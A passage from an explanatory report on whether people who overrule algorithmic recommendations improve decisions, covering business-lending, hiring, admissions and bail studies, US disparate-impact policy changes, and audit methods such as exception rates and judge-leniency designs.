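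At the end of November 2018, a random half of the lenders got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. Credit2B told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other half saw only the recommendation. Lenders could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, and the amounts they lent differed from it by 62% on average, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. After the slider appeared, departures from the recommendation grew by 18% more among lenders who had it than among the others. Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, which left their total lending no higher, and they moved credit towards customers with lower scores.

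Over the next two months, the share of credit that customers did not pay on time fell by 13% more in the treatment group. Customers' credit scores from an outside company also improved slightly more. The benefit came mainly from private firms without social media accounts, about which the model had the least information. Lenders with the slider did no better than the control group on public companies or on private firms that used social media.

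Discretion led to worse payment when several lenders competed for the same customer. But the treatment group's sales orders also grew much more, so lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The abstract of the published version, Costello, Down and Mehta's *Machine plus man* (2020), reports stronger effects in competitive markets but doesn't specify which ones. An auditor who judged these overrides only by late payments could mistake a deliberate business choice for poor judgment.

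Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and the study did not examine fairness between groups of people. Although the experiment was designed to study discretion, Credit2B's system didn't save the slider adjustments, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent.

Other experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the lender and the loan. In car lending, *Rise of the Machines* (2024) found that automated underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones, especially where their own interests might conflict with the lender's. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers at an online small-business lender added more profit when they used hard-to-quantify information and less when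 they had such conflicts of interest. How a lender introduces the software may also matter. In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question the software's recommendations.

### Federal policy on disparate impact in 2025 and 2026

Bhutta and colleagues point out that a lender's extra requirements can have an unlawful disparate impact even if the lender applies them equally. They doubt that stricter rules are always justified when the government bears most of the credit risk. Federal agencies have since largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases.

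In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact liability. That November the CFPB proposed eliminating it from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules, and it finalized the change in April 2026. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and HMDA reports barely cover what happens before an application.

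Enforcement had changed before the rule took effect. In its spring 2026 report to Congress, the bureau said it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

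The courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law. The National Urban League's suit was already the second against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). States also disagree with Washington. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

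Comparing overrides by race is still relevant under federal law because disparate treatment is still illegal. But a gap in override rates is only indirect evidence of disparate treatment, so an agency that wants direct evidence, such as an underwriter's email, has less reason to calculate the gap. Challenges to a strict savings rule that applies to everyone now fall mainly under the Fair Housing Act and state law. Someone who wants to sue under those laws can't find the software's recommendation in the public data. The lender has it in the complete file and could run much of Bhutta and colleagues' comparison on its own applications.

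The data may become less detailed. In February 2026 the CFPB asked for comments on continuing the collection, according to PolicyRisk's *CFPB Seeks Input on Ongoing Mortgage Data Collection* (2026). Critics of the reporting burden want fewer and simpler fields, closer to those used before 2018. NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for fair access to credit, replies that lenders already collect most of this information to underwrite loans.

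Lenders, too, could lose from a return to the old fields. In a broader sample that included applications without a software recommendation, Bhutta and colleagues found a gap of 11.6 points between Black and white applicants. Adjusting for the pre-2018 fields reduced the gap only to 8.4 points. Adding credit scores, debt ratios and loan-to-value ratios reduced it to 3.2. An auditor with only the old data could not have known that differences in these added measures could explain most of the remaining gap.

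## Hiring managers who overrule a job test

Employers can partly judge whether a manager was right to overrule a job test, because they see how long each hire stays. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied managers at 15 companies who could hire against a job test's recommendation. The managers who most often overruled the test hired people who left sooner.

### A test with three results

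All 15 companies were filling the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers agreed not to name it, but they compare it to data entry, grading standardised tests and call-centre work. Keeping workers longer was worth a lot of money, because the companies paid them to train for the first few weeks and half of those who left had gone within 99 days.

An outside company supplied the test, an online questionnaire about technical skills, personality, reasoning and hypothetical work situations. An algorithm used the answers to rate applicants green, yellow or red, with green for the most promising. About 48% were green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The employers encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. These managers were recruiters who generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

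The companies introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired before and after the change while adjusting for location, date, local unemployment and other factors. Across 265,648 hires, people hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. In an early draft, the gain was about 15%. Other employers might gain less, since these 15 companies had chosen to buy the test. Managers also used the test alongside their own judgment, so the gain doesn't show that the test would do better without them.

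### How the exception rate works

A manager with three vacancies has to choose between applicants, whereas a lender can approve everyone who qualifies. Hoffman and colleagues therefore count an *exception* for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired only the one with the worse test result. The *exception rate* is the number of exceptions divided by the largest number the manager could have made with the same applicants and vacancies.

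Suppose two managers each have six green applicants, four yellow applicants and three vacancies.

| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 2 green, 1 yellow | 1 green, 2 yellow |
| Green applicants not hired | 4 | 5 |
| Exceptions | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Most exceptions possible | 3 × 6 = 18 | 3 × 6 = 18 |
| Exception rate | 22% | 56% |

The maximum number of exceptions is 18 because a manager could hire three yellow applicants and pass over all six green ones. Dividing by this maximum makes it fairer to compare managers with different applicants. For example, a manager who sees only green applicants cannot make an exception.

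Manager A's exception rate equals the average in the study, which covered 445 managers and about 3,700 groups of applicants. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location and found that when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the workers hired stayed about 6% less time. A company whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its new workers about 15% longer than one whose managers were all at the 90th.

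The test also helped less where managers often ignored it. Introducing it increased how long hires stayed by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

### Private information or poor judgment

Managers who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires on average. A manager may have a good reason to hire a yellow applicant over a green one, such as an impressive interview or a sense that the green applicant didn't want the job. But if managers overruled the test only for reasons like these, those who did so more often should have ended up with better hires. Hoffman and colleagues therefore conclude that bias or mistakes must also play a part.

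In this study, "bias" means any preference that doesn't serve the employer, such as favouring candidates who share the manager's hobbies. The model treats managers' overconfidence in judging people at interview the same way. The study doesn't compare exceptions by race or sex, so it can't show whether the managers discriminated.

In some of the exceptions, the manager may not have overruled the test. The data record who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires. The problem is less likely in those groups but still possible, because several green applicants could have declined.

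The green applicants may also have been unusually weak in the months when managers passed them over. To check, the researchers looked at applicants who were passed over one month and hired later. Green applicants in this group stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The result was clearer when managers had hired red applicants first. The green applicants they passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red ones, and the yellow applicants about 12% longer.

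This comparison is the study's most direct evidence about individual exceptions, but it has a selective labels problem because green applicants who were never hired have no length of stay to compare. If managers were right never to hire the weakest green applicants and later hired only the better ones, the comparison would make the original exceptions look worse than they were.

There is fairly strong evidence that managers who often overruled this test did not help their employers by doing so. The evidence is weaker support for banning exceptions, because nobody randomly assigned managers more or less freedom. Costello and colleagues did randomise discretion among business lenders, and found that it improved repayment where the model had the least information about the customer. Hoffman and colleagues also expect managers' private information to matter more in complex jobs than in routine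 ones.

### What length of stay leaves out

The test's maker built its algorithm largely to predict who would leave, so judging managers by how long their hires stayed favors the test. Managers may have been looking for something else, such as accuracy or patience with customers.

Hoffman and colleagues addressed part of this concern using data on output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the companies. Managers who made more exceptions didn't hire more productive people. Their hires produced slightly less per hour, though the difference could be chance. But output per hour measures speed, and a call-centre worker can get through more calls by being less helpful on each one.

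Length of stay also reflects things that have little to do with ability. People may stay or leave depending on whether they can find a better job. If people with long commutes tend to leave sooner, a manager who gives them a fair chance will look worse on this measure.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Newer studies disagree on whether recruiters make hiring fairer or less fair. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied gender balance at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen an algorithm's list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can check or skip.

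The data cover 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for the rest. Kaya and Bogers calculated the share of women in the searchable database whom recruiters contacted for these vacancies and divided it by the same share for men. This works like an impact ratio, except that men are always the comparison group. For the algorithm, they did the same calculation with its top recommendations, taking as many for each vacancy as the recruiter contacted.

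| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted when the recruiter skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted when the recruiter checked the list | 0.85 |
| of these, from the algorithm's list | 0.79 |
| of these, from the recruiter's own later searches | 0.88 |

The recruiters reduced the imbalance in the algorithm's recommendations. Even among the candidates it had suggested, their choices were more balanced than its top recommendations. It isn't clear how they did this, because the search results hide names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have wanted more varied lists, consciously or not. They also suspect that the algorithm learned some of its imbalance from earlier decisions, which recruiters made when they could still see names and photos.

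Kaya and Bogers also conclude that people and the algorithm together produce fairer lists than either alone, but the evidence for this is weaker. The paper reports a gap of 0.063 between checking and skipping, but its own averages, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by only 0.041. Recruiters also chose which lists to check, based partly on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed to fill. The algorithm's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, which implies roughly 0.68 for the others. Differences between the vacancies could therefore explain much of the 0.041.

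A ratio below 1 doesn't prove bias here either, because the comparison includes everyone in the database, whether or not they suited the job. If Jobindex has many vacancies for electricians, recruiters will contact more men. Comparing candidates within each occupation partly solves this problem. Women were still under-represented in 74 of 87 job categories, with a ratio of 0.59 for electricians, but over-represented among candidates for executive and board positions, at 1.39.

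### Following a biased recommendation

The Jobindex recruiters corrected some of the algorithm's imbalance, but participants in a University of Washington experiment mostly copied the AI's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to choose candidates for 16 occupations. They ran an online experiment partly because access to real hiring data is "almost impossible", co-author Aylin Caliskan said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

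In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The researchers made these four about equally qualified and suggested their race through names and memberships in student and cultural groups. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Participants did the first round without help, then saw recommendations from a simulated AI with varying degrees of racial bias. The analysis covers 1,526 rounds.

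Without recommendations, participants showed no clear preference by race. For well-paid jobs, they picked both white candidates in 49% of rounds. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. When the AI's bias was milder, favouring white candidates for these jobs about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. The recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor.

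Participants had to choose three people, so they nearly always took at least one candidate from each group. The 90% figure is therefore not the share of selected people who were white. In the most biased version, about 95% of white candidates and 55% of the others got an interview, an impact ratio of 0.58. Participants reproduced most of the AI's bias and showed little of their own.

The design made the AI easy to follow, because a hurried participant choosing among four equally good candidates loses nothing by using the recommendation to break the tie. The experiment doesn't show that an experienced recruiter would reject a clearly better candidate on an AI's recommendation. But real recruiters often face several similar résumés and have little time, so a bias limited to close calls can still affect many people.

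Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that employers often use in bias training. Their choices appeared to be about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The European Commission's experiment with hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany suggests that reviewers can also add their own bias. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked these professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked without AI, some had a model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a model that used both and strongly favoured men.

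Participants given the biased model followed it as often as others followed the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. But they had a financial reason to trust a model they thought accurate, since their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done in an earlier task.

The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones. Some participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. An employer that replaced a biased tool with a fair one could therefore still get biased decisions.

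### Admissions officers and an arbitrary score

Experienced readers may pay less attention to a score when they have much other material. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective US university, using 19,545 applications from the 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. Both used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one learned from one year of past decisions and the other from two.

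The models were about equally accurate overall, but they scored 73.2% of applicants differently on a scale of 1 to 10. The average difference across all applicants was about 1.5 points. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. An applicant might get a 7 instead of a 5 only because the chosen model was trained on different data.

Where the scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The effect also didn't grow steadily with the gap between the scores, as it should have if officers had relied on the score they saw.

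Lee and colleagues say their data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. With an admission rate of 4%, one extra point would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The study shows that officers didn't simply follow the score, though it could still have had a modest influence.

The experiment can't show whether the officers gave the score little weight or used it but ignored small differences. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, with no cutoff, and officers also read essays and recommendation letters. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study, by contrast, had four minutes and explicit recommendations, so the two results are compatible.

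The experiment also did not test whether officers correct bias. Both models learned from the university's past decisions. If those decisions favoured some kinds of applicant, both scores could be biased in the same direction, and switching between them would not reveal the bias.

### What rankings or final hires alone would hide

An audit that averages a tool's rankings across jobs can miss problems in the tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined one vendor's screening algorithms across many employers and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions, which aggregate results would hide. The study covered 4 million applications for about 1,700 positions, according to Dunham (2026) in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, gave Dunham the example of a model that selects too many people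 from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced.

Even a position-by-position audit of rankings would not cover what recruiters do next. At Jobindex, the most balanced group of candidates came from searches recruiters ran themselves after checking the algorithm's list. An auditor who saw only the list would have found a ratio of 0.71 for those vacancies and might have concluded that Jobindex was contacting far too few women.

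An auditor who saw only the people contacted would have found a ratio of 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold, without knowing that the algorithm's own choices fell below it. That matters if the company later saves time by contacting the top recommendations automatically. An employer that restricts exceptions because of Hoffman and colleagues' findings takes a similar risk if its managers' exceptions have been making up for a biased test.

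Final hires also don't show whom the manager passed over. Suppose four of Manager B's six green applicants are women, and B hires one green man and two yellow men, passing over four green women and one green man. Pairing each yellow hire with each of these five applicants gives B's ten exceptions, and in eight of them a man was hired over a woman with a better result. The women did well on the test, so an audit of its results would find nothing wrong, and B's three hires could easily go unnoticed in a company-wide average.

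To find this pattern, an auditor needs every applicant's test result, hired or not, along with the manager's name and the date of each decision. The women may have turned the job down, so the auditor also needs a record of offers and refusals, which Hoffman and colleagues lacked. One group of ten applicants is weak evidence, but the average manager in their study hired from 18 such groups, which might be enough to show whether B keeps passing over women.

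## Bail judges: measuring whether overrides improve decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge an algorithm's risk score, which predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge can overrule it in either direction. The court can check a low-side override, which releases someone the algorithm would detain, by tracking whether the defendant misses court or is arrested again. It can't check a high-side override, which detains someone the algorithm would release, in the same way because a defendant in jail has no chance to skip court.

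The same selective labels problem limited the hiring study. Bail courts offer a way around it that employers usually lack, because some courts assign cases to judges largely at random.

### What the court's records can't show

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800. An algorithm that also released 800 would release 700 of the same people and 100 whom the judge detained. Misconduct here means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

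| | Defendants | Misconduct under the judge | Under the algorithm, if 10 of its extra 100 would offend | Under the algorithm, if 40 would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 700 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Only the judge releases | 100 | 20 | – | – |
| Only the algorithm releases | 100 | – | 10 | 40 |
| Total | | 104 | 94 | 124 |
| Rate among the 800 released | | 13.0% | 11.8% | 15.5% |

The court's records would be the same in the last two columns, because the judge detained the 100 people whose behaviour differs. But the judge does worse than the algorithm in one and better in the other.

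Judging the algorithm only by the 700 people whom both it and the judge would release can make it look better than it is. Their misconduct rate is 12%, below the judge's 13%, but using it as the algorithm's rate assumes that the 100 people the judge detained would have behaved like the 700. If the judge had good reasons to detain them and 40 would have offended, this method understates the algorithm's misconduct rate by 3.5 percentage points. In general, the error is the misconduct rate among everyone the algorithm would release minus the rate among those whom judges also released.

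In real data, this gap can leave an auditor knowing almost nothing. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges and first filled in the missing outcomes with extreme guesses. They found that 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm if every detained defendant would have behaved well, and that none did if every detained defendant would have offended.

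### Using lenient judges to fill the gap

The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city that the study doesn't name, and decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, they received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The highest arrest score triggered a recommendation to detain, which judges received in about 16% of cases. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. That comes to roughly 3,800 overrides toward detention (high-side) and 3,200 toward release (low-side). More than half of the overrides therefore have no outcome to check, because the defendants were detained.

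Angelova and colleagues start by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise a strict judge would look skilled just for releasing very few people. If a judge releases 75% of defendants, the comparison is with an algorithm that releases the 75% with the lowest scores. In symbols:

Δⱼ = Mⱼ − A(Rⱼ)

Rⱼ is the share of defendants that judge j releases, and Mⱼ is the misconduct rate among them. A(Rⱼ) is the misconduct rate the algorithm would produce if it released the same share. A positive Δⱼ means the judge did worse than the algorithm. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order gets a Δⱼ of zero, because the overrides reflect only a different threshold.

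Mⱼ comes directly from the court's records, but A(Rⱼ) includes people whom judges detained. To estimate it, the researchers rely on *quasi-random assignment*, which works much like a lottery although nobody draws lots. The court runs day and night, and about 60 judges rotate through its shifts. Which judge is on duty for defendants arrested at the same time and place is a matter of luck, so each judge should see a similar mix of people after adjusting for the time and shift.

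The judges differed widely in leniency, with release rates from just over 70% to more than 95%. This variation can be used to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge released everyone. Suppose that, among defendants with scores below some cutoff, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 12% of the defendants they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 13%. A straight line through those points reaches 14% at full release. For 1,000 such defendants, that means 140 cases of misconduct, compared with 117 among the 900 whom the more lenient judges release. The 100 they detain would therefore account for the other 23. This group total is enough to calculate A, even though nobody learns what any particular detained person would have done.

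Written out, the researchers fit this line across judges, separately for each score cutoff s:

misconduct rate among those released = aₛ + bₛ × release rate

At a release rate of 100%, the line gives aₛ + bₛ, the estimated misconduct rate for everyone at or below the cutoff. This is also the algorithm's misconduct rate if it releases exactly those people. The estimate was 13.8% for the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. Repeating this for a range of cutoffs and joining the results gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate the judges used.

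The last step accounts for chance. The average judge in the study had about 600 cases and released about 500 people, few enough that chance alone can move the misconduct rate among them by about three percentage points either way. Angelova and colleagues therefore estimate the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, and warn that their figures for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to rely on.

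### What the method assumes

| Assumption | What breaks if it fails | Evidence in this study |
|---|---|---|
| Chance decides which judge gets a case within a shift | A judge with harder cases looks unskilled, and the fitted line is wrong | Judges' caseloads were similar on every recorded characteristic |
| The line holds up to 100% release | If the last people released are riskier than the line implies, the algorithm looks better than it is | With a more cautious extrapolation, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm |
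| Judges aim only to prevent misconduct | A judge with a different aim looks unskilled | Results were similar for several definitions of misconduct |

The first assumption would fail at a bank that gives its hardest files to its most experienced underwriters. An auditor there would need another approach, such as blind re-review.

The second is harder to check. Many earlier studies of lenient and strict judges assumed that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would, plus some others. That would rule out differences in skill, which Angelova and colleagues set out to measure, so they avoid the assumption. They need only the average relationship between leniency and misconduct to be reliable. It could still mislead them if, for example, the more lenient judges also happened to be more skilled, because the line would then underestimate misconduct.

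Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the rate for all defendants would have been 14.7% had everyone been released, then only about 9% of those detained would have committed misconduct. That would mean judges as a group detained people who were, on average, safer than those they released. But each percentage point added to the 14.7% estimate raises the estimated rate for detained defendants by about six points. The 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the true rate among detained defendants could plausibly be as high as 20%.

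Money bail could explain a figure as low as 9%, though. The study counts people as detained if they stayed in jail because they couldn't pay, and being poor doesn't make a person dangerous.

### Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the defendants' misconduct rate under the judges was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. The researchers estimate that automating the decisions, without detaining more people, would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year. The version Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main findings.

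The study also compares judges with random release. If a court released people at random, its expected misconduct rate would be the average, 14.7%, however many people it released. About 69% of the judges had a higher rate, which is the basis for the claim that most judges override no better than chance.

The share of judges who did worse than the lottery is much less certain than the share who did worse than the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could be below half. An earlier draft, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022), includes results for two narrower definitions of release. Release normally counts if it happens at any time before the case ends, which can include a later judge's decision. When the researchers counted only releases within three days of the first hearing, 85% of judges did worse than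 the algorithm but only 48% did worse than the lottery. When they counted only releases without money bail, nearly all the judges still did worse than the algorithm, but just 8% did worse than the lottery.

The second check suggests that much of the worst performance came from judges' mistakes about who could pay. A judge who sets bail at $5,000 may expect the defendant to pay the usual 10% deposit and be released, or may intend the amount to keep the defendant in jail. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that the records don't show which. An auditor could find out only if judges recorded the result they intended.

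The differences between judges partly persisted over time, so they weren't just luck. Among the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half of the period, a judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point further above the algorithm's in the first half tended to be 0.69 points further above it in the second.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They were also fairer on average, with a smaller gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Their overrides reduced this gap but did not close it. About a third of all the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer. There was no sign that judges in this court gave up accuracy for racial fairness.

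### What the better judges did differently

To study these differences, Angelova and colleagues put judges with at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm in a low-skill group and everyone else in a high-skill group. Some "high-skill" judges may therefore have been slightly worse than the algorithm, and the group is broader than the best 10% of judges.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and the defendants in those cases had similar risk scores and were similar on the facts the algorithm used. An auditor therefore couldn't have used override rates to judge their skill, whereas hiring managers who overrode their test more often made worse hires. The groups also didn't differ clearly in experience, sex, race, party or legal training, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

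The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm didn't have. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. Low-skill judges did worse than the model of their decisions, but high-skill judges did better than theirs, so whatever else they considered helped them.

Most of that extra information was in the written report, since judges usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct.

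Low-skill judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail for defendants with the same risk score. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim, so they may not simply have been better at predicting behaviour. If a defendant stays out of trouble because of drug treatment, the judge chose a better condition of release but didn't necessarily pick a safer person to release. The study can't fully separate skill at prediction from skill at choosing conditions, and an auditor who credited the judge's predictions might recommend the wrong training.

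The clearest sign of poor judgment was how low-skill judges reacted after hearing a case in which someone already on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Such a case carries almost no information about the next defendant, yet these judges' release rate was about 6 percentage points lower over the following four shifts. High-skill judges' rate hardly changed. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the low-skill judges' rate reaching its lowest point two shifts after the case, when it was down about 12 points.

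Among all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one for white defendants. Most of the extra detentions were of people the algorithm rated low risk, and misconduct rates barely changed. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, so a yearly average would hide the drop. The researchers found it because they had the order of each judge's cases.

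They also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they set money bail. High-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while low-skill judges said they gave more weight to race. These answers fit the court records, but they come from a small group describing its own behaviour.

### How the authors would use the result

Angelova and colleagues argue that the right policy on discretion depends on which judge is using the algorithm, because strict rules would also stop the best judges from improving on it. They suggest teaching judges to ignore race and to consider a defendant's finances before setting money bail. They also suggest giving judges regular feedback on people they released who went on to commit misconduct. Designers could change the algorithm to include the facts that skilled judges use.

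Such feedback would still be one-sided, because judges would hear only about the people they were wrong to release, not those they were wrong to detain. A judge could reasonably respond by detaining more people. Feedback that also compared the judge's results with the algorithm's at the same release rate would be safer.

Where training doesn't work, the authors raise the possibility of constraining the least skilled judges. This would be difficult because their method can't reliably identify those judges. A court could use the method to decide that overrides as a whole need tighter rules, but it would need many more cases before restricting an individual judge.

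The study also reports that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7% and free about 1,950 more people a year. But the number of defendants who commit misconduct would rise from about 13 in every 100 to nearly 15. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm of jailing people who would have caused no trouble, which the misconduct rate doesn't measure.

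### Kentucky judges and the moderate-risk label

The mid-Atlantic study measures whether overrides were accurate. Research from Kentucky, which has used risk scores since 1976, shows how overrides can undo a reform. From March 2011 to July 2013, the state's score gave defendants up to 24 points, according to the Minneapolis Fed. A score of 5 or less counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high.

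Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them", in a brief that includes Kentucky as a case study. Stevenson's research on the state found that judges often overrode the recommendations and that releases rose only slightly. The early changes in how judges set bail faded as they returned to their old habits. In other places, releases rose after a court introduced a score and then fell back, sometimes within months. An auditor should therefore plot override rates by month, since a review of the first few weeks could find a level of compliance that doesn't last.

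Recommendations did influence some decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which Kentucky judges received a recommendation in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. This is compatible with the small rise in releases, because Albright's figure covers only marginal cases.

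Among defendants with moderate scores, judges were more likely to override the tool's recommendation and impose cash bail on Black defendants than on white ones, according to a 2019 study described by The Intercept (2020). Stevenson told the site that judges treated the moderate label as reassuring for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones. In slides on the Kentucky data, Albright reports a similar difference between Black and white defendants with the same algorithmic risk.

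The Kentucky Law Journal's *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias* suggests that the algorithm may be right and that judges introduce the bias by overriding it. That may be true, but a racial gap in overrides doesn't establish it. "Moderate" covers eight point totals, so an auditor should compare defendants with the same total. The auditor should also compare defendants who came before the same judge, because if judges in mostly white counties follow the tool more often, the state as a whole will show a racial gap even if no judge treats the two groups differently.

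Even a gap that remains after both checks doesn't show which defendants the judges misjudged. They might have been too harsh on Black defendants, too lenient on white ones, or both. To find out, researchers would need to estimate how often detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, as Angelova and colleagues did.

### Judges who have other aims

The method assumes that misconduct is the right thing to measure. Suppose a judge can release either a single mother with a 20% risk of missing court or a man with no children and a 15% risk, but not both. Many people would understand releasing the mother, but the method counts that choice as a mistake.

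Angelova and colleagues answer that the law in this city lets judges consider a defendant's personal circumstances only if they bear on the risk of misconduct, so a judge who pursues another aim is going beyond what the law allows. The method can then show that the judge falls short of the legal standard, but not whether the cause is poor prediction or different values.

They also tested some of the likely alternative explanations. One is that judges reasonably worry more about violence than about missed court dates. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Another explanation is that judges favour some groups of defendants, such as the young or those facing minor charges. Within every group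 the researchers examined by race, age, education and severity of charge, at least 74% of judges still did worse.

These tests make it unlikely that different priorities explain the whole result. They are weakest for violence. Violent arrests follow only about 2% of cases, and the 2022 draft found only a weak link between judges' overall performance and their performance on violent arrests. The tests also can't cover unrecorded aims, such as keeping a parent with a child, and they rely on arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol and whom they stop.

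Some of judges' other aims are less sympathetic. Albright explains the Kentucky results by arguing that a lenient recommendation protects the judge, since a release that goes wrong is easier to defend if the algorithm supported it. Elections seem to matter too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

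An auditor who measured quality by agreement with the algorithm would have recorded an improvement in those weeks. Decisions that sent defendants to jail because of the election date would have counted as correct.

The legal answer also doesn't extend to sentencing, where judges may lawfully weigh several aims at once, while the risk score usually predicts only one or two of them. Angelova and colleagues say this makes the effect of discretion hard to measure, and that the same problem arises in college admissions. A judge who gives a shorter sentence than the score suggests may have misread the risk, or may have decided that the crime didn't deserve more. The defendant's later record can help test only the first explanation.

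## Child-protection screeners in Allegheny County

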